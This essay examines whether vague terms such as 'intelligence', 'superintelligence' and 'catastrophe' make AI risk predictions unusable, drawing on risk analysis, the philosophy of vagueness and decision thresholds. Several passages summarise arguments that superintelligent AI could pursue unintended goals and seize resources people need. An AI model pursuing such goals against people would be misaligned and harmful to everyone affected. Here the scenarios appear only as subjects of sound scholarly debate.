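# How Precisely a Risk Must Be Defined Before Anyone Can Act on the Prediction

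## What a risk prediction says and how it can be imprecise

A risk prediction is a statement that some harm may happen. Governments, companies and households rely on such statements when they decide whether to build a flood wall, recall a product or buy insurance. Many AI researchers, and some of the companies that build AI, now make such predictions about AI systems more capable than any human. Critics often object that the words in these predictions, especially "intelligence" and "superintelligence", are too vague to support a forecast, let alone a policy. Their objection is about *definitional precision*, meaning how exactly a prediction states what would count as the predicted event.

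The prediction "superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe" can be called vague for four reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. First, the hazard, meaning the thing that would do the harm, is loosely defined. *Superintelligence* here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, but people could disagree about which machines qualify because "far exceeds" and "virtually all" are inexact. Second, the harm is unclear, since "catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths, a collapsed economy or the end of the human species. Third, "could" gives no probability, and fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as a near certainty. Fourth, the prediction has no date, so the absence of a catastrophe by any given year would not prove it wrong.

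### The risk triplet

Risk analysts have a standard way of taking such a sentence apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of such triplets:

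R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) filled in one line of such a list. The scenario was a fire or explosion, the likelihood was 0.01 percent, and the consequences were $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The likelihood multiplied by the financial damage is $10, the same as for a certain loss of $10. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss.

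The hazard is part of s in the triplet. Kaplan and Garrick treated a hazard as a source of danger, and their example was the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner. "Superintelligent AI" likewise identifies a source of danger without describing any sequence of events that leads from it to harm, so even an exact definition of superintelligence would complete only part of s. The complaint about "catastrophe" concerns x, and the complaint about "could" concerns p. The missing date also leaves p incomplete, because engineers generally express probability per unit of time, such as per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. The period matters because a 1 percent chance per year, if the years are independent, comes to about 63 percent over a century.

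A scenario in this scheme can be a broad category. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that an entry such as "pipe break" covers breaks of different kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, complained that no list of scenarios could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last category, "other", for every accident that nobody had thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that no such accident had occurred in all the years of experience. So even a scenario with almost no description can have a probability. This method works less well for x, the damage, because years without an accident provide little evidence of how much damage an unimagined one would do.

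The word "risk" never got an agreed definition. Kaplan recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define it. After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. Risk analysis continued anyway, so a field can evidently do without a shared definition of its central word.

### Vague, ambiguous, general and contested words

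People also use "too vague" to describe several different defects of language. In the philosophical sense, a word is *vague* when it has borderline cases that no fact settles. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* is "tall": a man whose height is 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and neither measuring him nor reflecting on the word will settle whether he is. An example closer to risk is a ferry that is borderline "seaworthy". If its owner admits that it is borderline, he admits that he does not know it is seaworthy, and he should not believe that it is.

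A word is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or it can mean a young person. "Probability" is a notorious example among risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick traced most of the confusion in a two-hundred-year quarrel to one school using the word for a frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, while the other used it for a degree of belief. A speaker can remove ambiguity by saying which meaning he intends. Vagueness is harder to remove, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Ordinary English offers no such meaning. A legislator who draws the line at eighteen is making a new rule for a purpose, and if he admits this, he doesn't have to prove that eighteen was already the true boundary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness in a word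 as a form of ambiguity, since one vague word corresponds to many readings that are more exact. The distinction is still worth keeping for risk predictions because ambiguity and vagueness have different remedies.

*Generality* is the property of covering many specific cases without being unclear. "Child" covers both boys and girls, and "a storm this winter" covers storms from any direction on any night of the season. A general term need not have borderline cases. "Prime number", for example, applies to infinitely many things and has a sharp boundary. Generality is useful in forecasting because the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. An engineer who predicts a pipe break somewhere in the plant will be right more often than a colleague who predicts a crack in one particular joint. When critics complain that nobody can tell *how* a superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe,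 whether by an engineered disease, a war or some route no one has imagined, they are objecting to the prediction's generality. They may well call the prediction "too vague", which is ambiguous because "vague" in everyday English can also mean "abnormally general".

People also disagree about the proper use of some words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) noted that people who disagree about whether a painting is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, but those who disagree about whether it is a work of art disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Their dispute may never end, even though both sides have respectable arguments. For Gallie, such a concept must credit someone with a valued achievement that has several parts, which people can rank in different orders. New circumstances can also change what counts as achieving it in unforeseeable ways. Each side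 must know that others use the word differently, and defend its own use against theirs. Gallie imagined a bowling championship without scores or umpires, in which one team prizes speed and another accuracy, and each team's supporters sincerely hold that their team plays the game best.

Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would meet his conditions, which would rule out "magnitude 7". "Safe" is a better candidate. One engineer may judge a reactor's safety by how seldom accidents happen, another by the worst accident possible, and a neighbour by who would have to live with the fallout. "Intelligence" also fits fairly well, because it is a term of praise for several abilities that people rank differently. Stipulating a definition will not end such a dispute, because the losing side will reply that the definition leaves out what matters most. Gallie considered the objection that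 the parties might be using one name for different things. He answered that they share a concept if their uses all derive from an exemplar whose authority everyone acknowledges. For intelligence, that exemplar is presumably human beings.

### The heap paradox

An old puzzle, traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC, makes vague terms look unusable. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain cannot make the difference, so two grains do not make a heap either, nor do three, and so on up to a million grains, which plainly do make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the same steps also run backwards, from a million grains to the absurd result that one grain is a heap. A critic could apply the argument to "superintelligent" by saying that solving one more problem never turns an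 ordinary program into a superintelligence, so solving any number of problems cannot do so either.

Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, partly because people use words like "heap" and "bald" successfully all the time. They disagree about where the mistake is. *Epistemicists* hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary which nobody can discover, so one of the steps is false. *Supervaluationists* hold that the word's meaning leaves the boundary open, and that a sentence is true when it is true on every admissible *sharpening*, meaning every exact reading that competent users would accept as reasonable. Both camps agree that a single grain is clearly not a heap and that a million grains clearly are.

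"Catastrophe" is vague in the same way. One person may draw the line at ten thousand deaths, another at a million, another at a hundred million. An event that kills a billion people is a catastrophe by all three thresholds, so the vagueness doesn't make a prediction of such an event any less clear. But if someone predicts a catastrophe and the event that follows kills fifty thousand, people could disagree forever about whether the prediction came true. The boundary between clear and borderline cases is also vague, but a billion deaths is nowhere near it. Forecasters could not avoid the problem by choosing better words. A rule against vague words in predictions would exclude "flood", "famine" and "war". Mahtani (2018) writes in *Vagueness* that anyone who wants precise terms has to look to the languages of logic and mathematics.

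### Imprecision and uncertainty

Definitional precision is how clearly a prediction describes its event. It is easy to confuse with *numerical precision*, which is the exactness of the stated probability, and with certainty. "A magnitude 7 earthquake, probability unknown" describes its event well once the speaker adds a region and a period, because seismologists could agree afterwards on whether it had happened, even though the speaker has no idea how likely it is. "A 90 percent chance of serious trouble" gives an exact number and sounds confident, but people could argue indefinitely about whether the trouble that came was serious.

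The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between uncertainty and imprecision with a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. Her problem is uncertainty if some method of inquiry could settle the question, and imprecision if no possible method could, because the question itself is then incomplete. Research can reduce uncertainty, but removing imprecision requires deciding what the words mean.

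Numerical precision is also different from certainty. Kaplan and Garrick described a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, from which someone draws one blindfolded. The probability of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower is exactly 0.632, but the person drawing is still in considerable doubt about the result. An engineer may be almost sure that a turbine will shut itself down between one and ten times a year, even though that estimate is rough. Some assessments contain no numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative assessments generally produce adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Even an adjective is more informative than a statement that something "could" happen.

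The basket was also meant to give meaning to the probability of events that happen only once. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is as confident in the horse as in a coupon draw with the same chance. On this view, a lack of data is no reason to withhold a probability, since people need probabilities most when data are short. But Kaplan and Garrick assumed only that people can judge which of two *meaningful* statements is more likely. Nobody can compare the chance of "serious trouble" with the coupon draw without some idea of what would count as serious trouble, so a loose definition makes the probability unclear too. Two forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and 50 percent may disagree about the future, or they may mean different things by "catastrophe."

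### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a method for making concepts more precise, called *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". It begins with examples and informal explanations that clarify which uses of the old word matter and what purpose the new concept should serve. Someone then proposes a replacement and judges it by the standards listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap: exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness in research, and simplicity. The replacement can be less similar to the old concept if it better meets the other standards. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish, against common usage, because the narrower concept served their research better. In a longer series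 of changes, scientists moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to temperature in degrees.

Carnap's explication of "confirms" shows how the method can expose an ambiguity. Scientists often say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. They may mean that the probability of H given the evidence, P(H | E), is above some threshold, say 90 percent, or only that it is greater than P(H), the probability before the evidence came in. An inspection that raises the probability of a dam failure from 1 percent to 5 percent confirms the failure only in the second sense. Two people who disagree about whether the evidence "supports" a warning can therefore both be right if they are using the word in different senses.

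Carnap thought that a concept needs explication, or replacement by a more exact concept, only when it is not exact enough for the purpose at hand. A forecast of "a bad storm" is exact enough for a fisherman deciding whether to leave harbour, but an insurer that has promised to pay out after bad storms needs a wind speed and a named weather station. The rough definition of superintelligence is probably exact enough for a foundation considering a grant for research on the subject, but a law that fines companies for building one needs a more exact definition. Since purposes differ, the same word can have several replacements, and no single one is correct for all of them.

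The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that a problem which disappears under a better definition was never a real one. That reply may work for puzzles about truth or confirmation, but it is less convincing for warnings. If a regulator replaces "catastrophe" with "more than 1,000 deaths", the definition excludes a permanent tyranny that kills few people, and those who feared it can fairly object that nobody has answered them. The standard of similarity is meant to prevent such losses. Brun (2016) reserves "explication" for work with theoretical aims and distinguishes it from making terms more exact for purely practical reasons, so a legal definition of a hazard would not count. The point about purpose still applies to such definitions, and it is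 more pressing for legislators than for theorists.

Sceptics about AI risk argue that a claim such as "superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe" can't be assessed because its terms are undefined. Fishermen stay in harbour on less exact warnings than this, though they have seen storms before. How exact a warning must be to justify a protective measure depends partly on the measure's *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which the measure is worth taking. The question is when imprecision makes a prediction unusable rather than just harder to use.

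## The argument that an undefined term defeats a risk claim

The objection that AI risk claims rest on undefined terms has three premises:

1. The prediction depends on a term, such as "intelligence", that has no agreed exact definition.
2. Without an exact definition, nobody can estimate how probable the harm is or how large it would be.
3. A claim whose probability and size nobody can estimate gives no reason to act.

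If all three premises are true, a warning about superintelligent AI gives no reason to act. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. In the notation of the risk triplet, premise 2 means that a loosely defined scenario s leaves p and x without values. The argument would not show that AI is safe. The claim "superintelligent AI would be harmless" contains the same undefined term, so a sceptic who accepts the argument must give up that claim too.

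### The sceptics' case

XiXiDu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, gave the plainest version of this argument in *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012). He complained that people say an AI would have an "intelligence advantage" as if that explained the advantage. He compared the word "intelligence" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and proposed two tests. The first is to delete the word. He thought a prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world loses nothing if it mentions only the nanotechnology and the takeover. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and check whether the sentence still fits exactly the same outcomes.

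In a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu stated premise 2 almost word for word, saying that nobody can estimate the probability and magnitude of an AI's advantage using a concept this vague. He compared this to *Star Trek*. Ron Moore, a former writer on the series, recalled that the writers typed "tech" wherever they needed a way out of a plot problem, and science consultants supplied the jargon later. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* contains a similar complaint, that people treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" that can produce endless novelty.

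Keith Adams of Pebblebed, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence", so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. Adams is a venture investor and former AI researcher who helped start FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, in 2013. He thinks abbreviations such as AGI only make an intuitive idea sound technical, and he calls the probability of an AI catastrophe "a type error, not a number". He argues that before taking extreme measures, such as nationalising the AI industry or banning whole branches of research, people should demand a formalism at least as stringent as computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

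Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fear of AGI to three related fallacies, and in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Calling AGI an illusion is different from calling the term undefined. To show that AGI is an illusion, a critic has to know roughly what it would be, and someone who concludes that it will never exist has assessed the prediction and rejected it, which is impossible according to premise 2. A sceptic therefore can't say that the same claim is both too unclear to assess and false.

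In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the hypothesis that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He objects that the hypothesis's assumptions about growth lack support. Whether or not this objection is correct, he could make it without an agreed definition of intelligence.

### Intelligence as a label

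Most people who warn about AI would agree that definitions of intelligence and AGI vary. XiXiDu quoted the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that experts offer almost as many definitions of intelligence as there are experts, and Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls AGI "such an ill-defined concept". The dispute over premise 1 is about whether the prediction depends on a definition.

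Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence, think an undefined term doesn't defeat a risk claim. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "intelligence" as a label for a capability that people have observed. Over thirty years, they point out, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They use "intelligence" to mean whatever it is about human brains that accounts for this difference. A commenter on XiXiDu's post made the same point with iron ore. Before modern chemistry, people could describe it only as a rock of a certain appearance from which a certain process yielded iron. Smelters could still use the name to identify which rocks to collect, even though it explained nothing.

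In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, as a physicist might define an engine as anything that turns other energy into motion. That work is predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome. Prediction has an exact measure, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days like today. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 when it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it doesn't, an average of −0.50. One who says 99 percent averages −0.93, so exaggerating lowers the score. Steering has no such universal measure, because it depends on the intended outcome, and two opposing generals can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger lies in where a superintelligence would steer, and steering is the harder part of their definition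 to measure.

A label of this kind works best when the abilities it covers tend to occur together. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" covers many separate claims, about boxing, wrestling, grip and biceps, and nobody bothers to distinguish them because they will probably all be true or all be false. If Tyson is compared with Arnold Schwarzenegger, each man may win some tests and lose others, and calling one of them "stronger" is much less informative. Machines may be more like the second case, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster and be useless at everything else. A prediction about machines may therefore have to specify which abilities matter.

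In *The singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers first stated the argument for an *intelligence explosion* in terms of intelligence, then restated it without the word. The idea is that an AI better than people at designing AI would design a still better one, and so on. In the restated version, G is any *self-amplifying* capacity, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. The ability to design AI systems might be one. G will then keep growing from one generation to the next unless something interferes. If another capacity, such as skill at scientific research, tends to rise with G, it will grow too.

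The remaining dispute is mostly factual. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, forty-nine generations bring a more than hundredfold increase. But Chalmers allowed that returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent. Some imprecision remains because percentages require a scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up this difficulty in *Can intelligence explode?* (2012), asking what it could even mean for intelligence to explode. Still, researchers can check whether AI systems are getting better at building AI systems without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

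### Estimates without a definition

Yvain, the LessWrong user to whom XiXiDu was replying, rejected the comparison with magic. He wrote that saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or lazy competitors. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out luck, greater numbers and better weapons. Both statements are informative even though neither describes muscles or synapses.

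Another commenter asked how anyone could tell such a general from a lucky one. One in sixteen ordinary generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance. If luck and skill are equally likely explanations beforehand, and a skilled general always wins, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of skill after four victories at 16/17, or about 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred has that much skill, the probability is only about 14 percent. Neither calculation requires a definition of tactical skill. However, both require an estimate of how common it is, which is hard to make without saying what sort of skill is meant, so a loose term makes the results less reliable.

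The participants in the same exchange also disagreed about how much of an advantage greater intelligence gives. One argued that a human commander would beat a dog in every battle, even if somebody read the dog Clausewitz's *On War*, and expected minds far above the human level to have a similar advantage over people. His opponent replied that some activities have a best possible strategy. Computers have worked out perfect play in checkers, and the result is a draw, so an ordinary person with access to the solution could draw against any superintelligence. If war and commerce are like checkers, extra intelligence soon stops helping. A better definition of intelligence would not have settled this disagreement.

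The history of the thermometer is better evidence against premise 2, because people measured temperature long before they had a theory of it. Chang (2004) examined how they did so in *Inventing temperature measurement and scientific progress*. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book). Makers needed *fixed points*, such as the boiling of water, that always occur at the same temperature, but they could not verify that a point was fixed without a thermometer they already trusted.

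Thermometers set to the same fixed points still gave different readings between those points. NYU's notes reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers, all set to read 0 and 100 at the fixed points. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter would have needed to know the temperature already. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Yet all three readings rose with temperature across the points compared, so the thermometers could show that one room was warmer than another, even though they gave different figures for the difference.

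In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose readings agreed best with one another when the instruments differed, and stopped asking which substance was correct. Air thermometers did best. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else and eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough. Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. If experimenters had refused to measure temperature until they had an exact definition, they would probably never have got one, so premise 2 is false as a general rule.

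A sceptic can reply that thermometers at least gave repeatable readings. A good one returned to about the same mark whenever its owner put it in melting ice, even if his neighbour's thermometer had different marks. Machine intelligence has no equivalent of melting ice. The nearest thing is a repeatable contest, which is how people rate strength at chess and go, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI trying to take over the world. This is a good reply, but the problem it identifies is a lack of repeatable measurements rather than of an exact definition. An agreed definition would not supply those measurements, and researchers can make some of them, for narrower abilities, without one.

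A measure may also be unreliable outside the range in which it was tested. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. According to NYU's notes on high temperatures, critics thought his estimates were too high and saw no reason to think that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. Chang found that the critics' own standards were just as poorly established, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". Even Regnault's tests went only to about 340 °C. Wedgwood could be sure that his kiln was hotter than boiling water and still be badly wrong about how much hotter. Anyone who extends a measure of today's AI systems to superintelligence has the same problem, and may be right about the direction of the risk but wrong about its size.

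### The forest fire

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for a definition by comparing the danger to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. If machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and boiled the oceans with waste heat, they argue, people would die even if they had never agreed on what "intelligence" means.

The fire analogy refutes the view that a hazard must be harmless because nobody can define it. It doesn't support the prediction itself, because the statement about the machines is conditional, and the sceptic doubts that the condition will ever be met. A statement of the same form can be true of a hazard that doesn't exist. If a dragon breathes fire on a village, the village will burn however its residents define "dragon", but that doesn't give them a reason to replace their roofs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their prediction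 separately. They claim that superintelligent machines would pursue goals, that nobody would have intended those goals, and that the machines would do better by taking resources that people need to survive. Someone who accepts the analogy can still reject any of these claims.

A closer comparison is with a person who predicts a fire before it starts. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, which does not exist, but a villager of the time could still predict that dry thatch beside a forge would catch fire, because people had seen many roofs burn. He needed that record, but he didn't need a definition or a correct theory of fire. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees comes closer to being evidence, because a more capable species did gain control over the fate of a less capable one. However, it is a single case, and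 chimpanzees did not design humans.

### Hardness in place of intelligence

Adams proposes *hardness* as an exact alternative. One of his examples is the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It belongs to a class of problems, called NP-complete, for which computer scientists know how to check an answer efficiently but not how to find one efficiently. Almost all of them believe that no efficient method of finding one exists, though Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved this. The limit would apply to any program, however clever. Adams concludes that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people, and that engineers could build barriers out of them, as cryptographers already do.

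Hardness in this sense describes how the worst-case work grows as the problem gets larger without limit, for a program that must always find the exact answer. Particular cases can be easy. There are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips through twenty cities, but a standard method finds the shortest in roughly 400 million steps, which takes a laptop seconds. With sixty cities, the same method needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps. Even then, a delivery company can usually settle for a good route. For ordinary distances, where a detour is never shorter than going direct, an efficient method guarantees a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

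We can't infer which side will win a contest from a limit on what both sides can compute. Computer scientists have proved, for example, that chess extended to boards of any size has no efficient general solution, which no one has proved for the route problem. The program Stockfish still beats every human player, because it only has to play better than its opponent. An AI that competed with people for resources would likewise only have to do better than they did. The limits apply to humans too, and they did not prevent humans from building hydrogen bombs.

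Cryptographers rely on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, but an intruder can still steal the key or trick someone into handing it over. Adams doesn't claim to have an exact method for applying their approach to AI safety. His argument counts against stories in which a superintelligence can calculate anything, and he is right that people who worry about AI sometimes assume it has such powers without arguing for them. But although "hardness" has an exact meaning, most of the predictions aren't about how hard problems are to compute.

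Adams's own history of the concept also counts against premise 2. He recounts that early programmers kept running into problems that looked straightforward but that they could not solve efficiently, and that complexity theory grew out of this experience. A programmer who had struggled with several large routing problems had good reason to expect trouble with the next one, years before anyone defined NP-completeness. That rough expectation could have kept him from promising a customer the perfect route on a deadline. Adams demands his formalism only before extreme measures, and a promise to a customer is a much smaller matter than nationalising an industry. Whether a rough estimate can also justify extreme measures is a question about premise 3.

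## When a prediction is precise enough to act on

A rough estimate is enough to justify a measure if the measure is worth its cost across the whole range of the estimate. Suppose that a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, so that the expected loss is p × L. A protective measure costs C and removes a share e of that loss. Anyone who takes the measure expects to bear C + (1 − e) × p × L in total, while anyone who does nothing expects to lose p × L. The measure is worth taking when the first sum is smaller, which simplifies to:

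e × p × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives p > C / (e × L). The right-hand side is the action threshold.

Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage to a house, and a barrier that prevents 80 percent of the damage costs $400 a year. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 400 / (0.8 × 100,000), or 0.5 percent a year. If the owner thinks the chance is between 2 and 4 percent, he should buy the barrier, and he has no reason to pay a hydrologist for a better figure. If the barrier costs $3,000 a year, the threshold rises to 3.75 percent, which falls inside his range, and a better estimate could change his decision.

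Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument was that a claim gives no reason to act if nobody can estimate its probability and size. A person who can give only a wide range may still know which side of the threshold the risk lies on, though the premise may hold for someone who has no idea whether the chance is one in two or one in a trillion. Keith Adams, who demands a formal theory before governments take extreme measures, is right that such measures need stronger grounds, because a large C raises the threshold. The probability or the harm must then be greater, but the estimate needs to be more exact only when the rough one straddles the threshold.

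The formula multiplies probability by consequence, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to that product applies here too. People who would rather avoid ruin than save money on average can adjust the formula by counting a ruinous loss as more than its face value. C must also include whatever the measure gives up. If the measure is banning a drug, for example, C includes the illnesses the drug would have cured.

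### Testing a measure on every reading

A vague word makes the probability p and the loss L depend on how we read it. Someone who draws the line for "catastrophe" at a million deaths will give a lower probability than someone who draws it at ten thousand, and will also have a larger average loss in mind. Their thresholds for acting will differ too, because the threshold depends on L.

A vague term is precise enough for a decision if the same available measure is best under every sharpening, or reasonable exact reading, of the term. If the best measure depends on the sharpening, someone has to deal with the vagueness before choosing.

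In an invented case, every measure removes half of the expected loss, so e = 0.5. On a narrow reading of "catastrophe", the probability is 0.01 and the loss is 3,000, in whatever unit the decision-maker uses. On a wide reading, which includes everything in the narrow one, the probability is 0.10 and the average loss is 800. The benefit of a measure is 0.5 × 0.01 × 3,000 = 15 on the narrow reading and 0.5 × 0.10 × 800 = 40 on the wide one. Subtracting the measure's cost gives its net benefit.

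| Cost of the measure | Net benefit, narrow reading | Net benefit, wide reading | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | +30 | Yes on both |
| 25 | −10 | +15 | Only on the wide reading |
| 50 | −35 | −10 | No on both |

Two people could disagree about what "catastrophe" means and still agree to take the measure costing 10 and reject the one costing 50. Only the measure costing 25 requires them to resolve that disagreement. So a critic who calls a prediction too vague to act on has to say which action they mean.

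The test applies the supervaluationists' standard, so "this measure is worth taking" counts as true only if it is true on every sharpening. The philosopher Susanna Rinard reached a similar rule in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) for people whose opinions fit a set of probabilities better than any single figure. She treated such a set as a case of vagueness. On her view, an action is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every probability in the set, and definitely impermissible if it is impermissible under every one. If it is permissible under only some of them, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

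That leaves the person deciding on the measure costing 25 without an answer. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Robert Williams considered how to choose in such cases. His main example is someone who must make a self-interested choice when no fact settles whether he will still exist to enjoy the results. Williams thought this person must resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, but that his choice then constrains his later ones. On this view, a government that adopted the wide reading to justify the first half of a programme could not switch to the narrow reading to cancel the second half unless something else had changed.

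Taking a measure only if it is worth its cost on every reading would be a simpler rule, but it can lead a committee to reject two measures that would together be worth taking on every reading. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) makes this objection to similar rules for imprecise probabilities, and it also applies to vague words. Suppose a committee considers the measure costing 25, which loses 10 on the narrow reading and gains 15 on the wide one. It then considers moving money from protection against milder harms to protection against the worst ones. This would reduce the expected loss from the worst harms by 15 and increase the expected loss from milder harms by 25, so it gains 15 on the narrow reading and loses 10 on the wide one. Under this rule the committee will reject both, even though together they gain 5 on either reading if their effects simply add up.

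Rinard's rule avoids part of this problem. On every reading, one of the two proposals was worth taking, so rejecting both is wrong on every reading, even though neither rejection is definitely wrong by itself. The committee would also do better to consider the proposals together.

Requiring both readings to agree also favours doing nothing, for no good reason. If the committee rejects the measure costing 25 because it is not worth taking on one reading, it has chosen inaction, which is the wrong choice on the other reading. A split result therefore supports neither the sceptic who says that nobody should act until the terms are clear nor the person who wants action. The committee could look for a cheaper measure that is worth taking on both readings, or ask which harms it meant to prevent. It could also give each reading a weight. Equal weights give an average benefit of 27.5, slightly more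 than the cost, but it is hard to say what would make equal weights correct, since there is no hidden fact about which reading of "catastrophe" is right.

### Grading the harm

In this example, the committee would be better served if the forecaster replaced the word with a probability for each level of harm. The following figures fit both readings.

| Harm | Chance of this level | Chance of this level or worse | Expected loss |
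|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 10% | 8 |
| 600 | 3% | 6% | 18 |
| 1,200 | 2% | 3% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1% | 30 |

The expected losses add up to 80, so a measure that halves them is worth 40. The measure costing 25 is now worth taking and the one costing 50 is not, however anyone defines a catastrophe. People who used the narrow reading got a lower total because they left out the first three rows, which account for 50 of the 80.

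Kaplan and Garrick recommended plotting the third column against the first, and called the result a *risk curve*. Defining "catastrophe" by size means drawing a line on this curve at some level of harm, and moving the line changes what the forecaster counts. With the line at 1,200, for example, the benefit is 27 and the measure costing 25 just passes, but with the line at 3,000 the benefit falls to 15 and the measure fails. A single line can still be useful as a shared target, as with the 1.5 °C limit on global warming, but a decision-maker who sees only the chance of crossing it loses information.

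When each wider reading of a risk includes the narrower ones, a measure that is worth its cost on the narrowest reading is worth it on all of them, as long as it doesn't make the milder harms worse. A measure that fails on the widest reading may still be worth its cost, because that reading can leave out some harms. The measure costing 50 failed on the wide reading, which omits harms below 200. If those harms added another 20 to the expected loss, the measure would break even.

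Grading removes the vagueness about where to draw a line along a scale, but it has limits. A measure may work better against some levels of harm than others, and then the forecaster needs a separate e for each row. More seriously, the table requires a single scale for all the harms, and grading doesn't settle what that scale should measure. Deaths and money fit on one fairly easily, but a permanent tyranny that kills few people has no obvious row. Someone must decide how bad it is compared with the deaths, and people who disagree about that will not agree on the table.

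### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found the field of decision analysis, proposed a stricter standard for describing an uncertain event. A description passes his *clarity test* if a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen could say whether the event happened without any further judgment about what the words mean. "The river gauge at the town bridge will read above five metres before 1 January" passes, but "There will be a serious flood this winter" fails, because a clairvoyant who foresaw water in eleven cellars would still have to decide whether that counted as serious.

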